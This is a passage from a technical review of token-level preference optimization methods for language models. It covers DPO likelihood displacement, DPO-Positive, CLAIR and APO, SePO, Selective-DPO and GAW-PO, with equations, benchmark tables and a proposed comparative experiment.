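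This assumes that each shared word is at least as likely after the chosen word as after the rejected one. If a shared word's probability were 0.95 after the rejected word instead of 0.6, its log-probability in the chosen response would rise by 0.01. A correct word often makes the rest of a text easier to predict, but not always.

Yuan and colleagues then tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small with DPO to label the sentiment of tweets. The log-probability of the chosen response rose when the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative". It fell when both labels were followed by "sentiment", and fell further when they were followed by "sentiment based on my judgement".

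The token-level measurements show a similar pattern. Cosine similarity is the inner product of two gradients divided by the product of their lengths, so a value of 1 means they point in the same direction. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" had a cosine similarity below zero, while those for identical words had a much higher similarity, close to 1 in some cases. Gradients thus separate contrasting words from shared ones, which similarity of meaning may not do.

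The experiment only partly supports the theory. For both versions with a shared ending, the measured gradients met the condition under which the chosen response should become more likely, but it became less likely. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the approximation behind the two equations, which is accurate only for small steps, was too inaccurate here.

### Protecting the chosen response

As Yuan and colleagues recount, Pal and colleagues (2024) had already seen chosen responses become less likely when the two responses were separated by a small edit distance. Their remedy, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty that applies only when the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model:

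$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta[\rho(y_c) - \rho(y_r)] - \lambda\max(0, -\rho(y_c))\big)$$

While the penalty applies, the chosen response's gradient is weighted $(\beta+\lambda)/\beta$ times as heavily as the rejected one's, or six times with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. For the second row of the table above, the combined direction becomes 6 × (2, 0) − (3, 1) = (9, −1). The chosen response now becomes more likely, but the rejected one rises faster, in a ratio of 26 to 18. Protecting the chosen response can have this effect when the two gradients are this similar, though it need not last, because the penalty stops once the chosen response has recovered.

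Razin and colleagues use the name *likelihood displacement* for the fall in the chosen response's probability. Their remedy, as Dutulescu and colleagues describe it, is to filter out pairs with similar representations. The last-layer model suggests why representations are relevant. There, the inner product of two token gradients is

$$\langle g_c^i, g_r^j\rangle = \langle h_c^i, h_r^j\rangle\,\langle e_c^i - p_c^i,\; e_r^j - p_r^j\rangle$$

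where $h$ is the hidden state before the token, $p$ is the list of predicted probabilities, and $e$ has a 1 for the actual token and zeros elsewhere. Similar hidden states followed by the same word therefore produce similar gradients. Lightly edited copies are full of such combinations.

A pair of responses that differs by one word is the easiest to align position by position, and its label is the easiest to interpret. But it can also be the riskiest for plain DPO, because the two responses share nearly all of the text after the edit. A filter that removes similar pairs would discard many of the examples that locate an error most precisely.

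Yuan and colleagues propose two ways to keep them. One divides each gradient by its norm before subtracting. To the same approximation as before, this always raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, including in the second row.

The other, Sparse Preference Optimization, learns a mask for each response. With $m = 1$ for a token it keeps and $m = 0$ for one it ignores, the loss is

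$$-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_i m_c^i s_c^i - \sum_j m_r^j s_r^j\Big) + \kappa\Big(\sum_i m_c^i + \sum_j m_r^j\Big)$$

The second term adds a penalty of $\kappa$ for each token the mask keeps, which is meant to leave only the words that distinguish the responses. But a mask trained on this loss could lower it by keeping chosen tokens with high scores and rejected tokens with low ones, where the model has already moved in the right direction. A decisive word that the model still gets wrong would lower the margin, so the mask would tend to drop it.

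### Revised answers and the APO losses

Training on very similar pairs can be dangerous, but there is also evidence that revisions make good training data. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues created the revised answers described earlier with a method called Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR). Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers a prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo revises the answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging while changing as little as possible. The original becomes the rejected response, and the revision becomes the chosen one.

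The table compares CLAIR's pairs with the paper's other three data sets. The first column of figures shows the share of the distinct tokens in a pair that appear in both responses. The other columns show the change in the model's score on MixEval-Hard, in points. "Best" is the highest of 18 checkpoints. APO-down, a companion to APO-zero, lowers the probability of both responses, but lowers the rejected one's more.

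| The two responses | Shared tokens | DPO, best | DPO, mean | APO-zero, best | APO-down, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer and a revision (CLAIR) | 43% | 0.6 | −1.7 | 7.7 | −1.1 |
| Both from the model itself | 39% | 4.0 | 0.6 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Both from other models | 18% | 1.1 | −0.7 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| The model's answer and a separate one by GPT-4 Turbo | 24% | −5.0 | −6.9 | −1.7 | −6.5 |

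GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses in both the first and last rows, but the revisions did far better, so a stronger writer is not enough. The table also fits the warning about plain DPO, which gained little from the revisions while APO-zero gained a lot. On a later version of the benchmark, however, DPO's mean gain was 2.8 points with the revisions and 2.7 with the model's own pairs, so DPO is not consistently weak on revised data. APO-zero's 7.7-point gain also comes from choosing the best checkpoint on the test itself, and its mean gain was only 2.9 points.

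APO-zero changes how much each response's gradient counts, but it doesn't eliminate entanglement, since both responses still share the model's parameters. DPO always gives the two gradients equal weight, while APO-zero weights each by $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, where $z$ is $\beta$ times that response's log-ratio. If $z$ is 0 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one, the weights are 0.25 and 0.045. Once the rejected response has become much less likely, APO-zero nearly stops pushing it down, while it continues to push the chosen one up. This only partly protects the chosen response, because the upward push also weakens if that response has already lost a lot of probability.

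The success of APO-down in the third row suggests that a falling chosen probability isn't always a fault. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues estimate that models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of those chosen responses, so making them more likely could make the model worse. They also found that the probabilities changed in similar ways during training on CLAIR's revisions and on the separate GPT-4 Turbo answers, although the benchmark results were very different. A plot of the two log-probabilities can reveal entanglement, but it can't show whether the model has improved.

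CLAIR's pairs are also less similar than the name "minimal revision" suggests. Turning one response into the other takes about 1,100 character edits on average, and their token overlap is only slightly higher than that of two separate answers from the same model. The results support focused revisions but don't test pairs that differ by a single word. The closest evidence on such pairs comes from TAB-PO, where adding a likelihood term for uncertain chosen tokens helped on JSON records with one small error.

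### Choosing tokens without a match

Several methods identify important tokens without comparing the text of the two responses. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces SePO, which first trains a small "oracle" model with DPO. Each token's score is the log of the ratio of its probability under the oracle to its probability under the model before DPO. A larger model then trains on the 30% of chosen tokens with the highest scores and the 30% of rejected tokens with the lowest, using their average log-probabilities.

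With a 1.1-billion-parameter oracle, SePO gave Llama 2 Chat 13B a length-controlled win rate of 17.5% on AlpacaEval 2, against 16.4% for SimPO and 13.7% for DPO. On the 7-billion-parameter version, the figures were 14.4%, 13.6% and 7.8%. SePO's win rate on that model rose from 8.4% with a tenth of the tokens kept to 14.8% with half, then stayed at about 14.7% as more were kept. So leaving tokens out saves effort here, but it can't be the main reason for SePO's lead over SimPO.

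The choice of rejected tokens seems to matter more. On the smallest model, penalizing 90% of the rejected tokens instead of 10% lowered the win rate at four of five settings for the chosen tokens. SePO did less well in mathematics and coding, where it beat every other method in only 40% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues suggest that skipping tokens interrupts the reasoning the model should learn from.

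Identical openings are a problem for SePO too. If a shared token has a high oracle score, SePO usually keeps it only in the chosen response and makes it more likely. If the score is low, SePO usually keeps it only in the rejected response and makes it less likely.

*Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (Dong, 2025) introduces Selective-DPO, which uses a better model as the reference. From the chosen response, it selects tokens that are more likely under the reference than under the model being trained, and from the rejected response, tokens that are less likely. It keeps 40% of the tokens in each response and applies the DPO loss only to those.

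Most of Selective-DPO's gain seems to come from the reference model. On Arena-Hard, a model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 13.4% with DPO and 14.5% with Selective-DPO and a reference of the same size. With a 10-billion-parameter reference, Selective-DPO reached 22.5%. Dong gives no result for DPO on all tokens with the larger reference. The nearest comparison is Selective-DPO with 80% of the tokens, which scored 19.3%, so choosing fewer tokens may add about 3 points. Keeping only 20% lowered the score to 18.7%.

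### GAW-PO: weighting by the effect of an update

GAW-PO, the method of Dutulescu and colleagues, works directly on the interaction that Yuan and colleagues describe. For each rejected token, it computes the inner product of the token's gradient with the gradient of the paired chosen response, and another with the average gradient of all chosen responses in the data. The larger of the two is the token's alignment $a^t$. A high value means that penalizing the token would also push down something useful. The token's weight is

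$$w^t = \sigma\Big(-\frac{a^t}{\max_k |a^k|}\Big)$$

Chosen tokens keep a weight of 1. The weights of rejected tokens can only range from 0.27 to 0.73, because the fraction always lies between −1 and 1. Every rejected token therefore loses at least a quarter of its usual penalty, including the conflicting tokens, whose weights Dutulescu and colleagues describe as close to 1.

Unlike a comparison of input embeddings, this measure can distinguish two uses of the same word. In a chemistry example, "acid" had a low weight where the rejected response used it correctly and a high weight where it used it wrongly. Calculating the measure requires gradients, which Dutulescu and colleagues approximate with a small set of added parameters. The calculation took 63 GPU-hours for 209,000 pairs, while a training run took 40, but other runs can reuse the weights.

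On OLMo 3 7B, GAW-PO averaged 42.0 over the eleven benchmarks, compared with 41.3 for TIS-DPO, the next-best method, and 41.0 for DPO. However, GAW-PO's learning rate was five times DPO's. In a separate test where both used the higher rate and a $\beta$ of 0.1, they behaved similarly, so GAW-PO's one-point lead over DPO may have little to do with token weights.

The more convincing result came from reducing $\beta$, which lets the model move further from the reference. At 0.002, plain DPO lost almost all of its ability, while GAW-PO had its best score. Two controls at this setting separate the choice of tokens from the weaker penalty:

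| Weights on rejected tokens | Average of 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (coding) |
|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 47.8 | 75.4 |
| 0.489 for every token, GAW-PO's average | 45.7 | 62.4 |
| Random, between 0 and 1 | 44.5 | 53.9 |

Most of the recovery comes from roughly halving the penalty on the rejected response. The smaller penalty makes it easier for the chosen response to become more likely. It also stops shared openings from cancelling, so training makes them more likely, as in TD-DPO. Selecting tokens instead of weighting them equally adds another 2.1 points. More than half of that gain comes from HumanEval+, and the average gain on the other ten benchmarks is 1.0 point. Since each figure is a mean of three runs, this is still better evidence for token selection than most of the methods above provide. It supports reducing the penalty on useful parts of a rejected response, including parts that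 have no matching word in the chosen one.

### An experiment to decide between the weightings

No one has published a comparison that reverses the weights while holding everything else fixed. The data from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues would suit such a comparison because they include revisions, separate GPT-4 Turbo answers and pairs written by the model itself for the same prompts. The comparison should use a single matching method to sort the tokens after the shared opening into identical words, contrasting words such as "Paris" and "Lyon", and words with no counterpart.

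One model would then train with double weight on identical words, another with double weight on contrasting and unmatched words, and a third with equal weights. Two more controls would shuffle the uneven weights among the later tokens of each response. Every version should give each response the same total weight, keep shared openings at a weight of 1 in both responses so that they cancel, and leave out any extra likelihood term. Each version would need several runs, because OTPO's token weights added only 0.8 points beyond what equal totals achieved.

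If the type of data explains the disagreement, emphasizing identical words would work better on the model's own pairs, and emphasizing differences would work better on the revisions. If emphasizing differences worked better on both, that would support AAO's side. If the shuffled weights did equally well, the choice of tokens would not matter. Repeating the test with a likelihood term on the chosen response would separate two possible benefits of emphasizing differences. If the advantage disappeared, that would suggest the weighting had mainly protected the chosen response from entanglement. If it remained, that would suggest the weighting had helped the model learn which words earned the preference.
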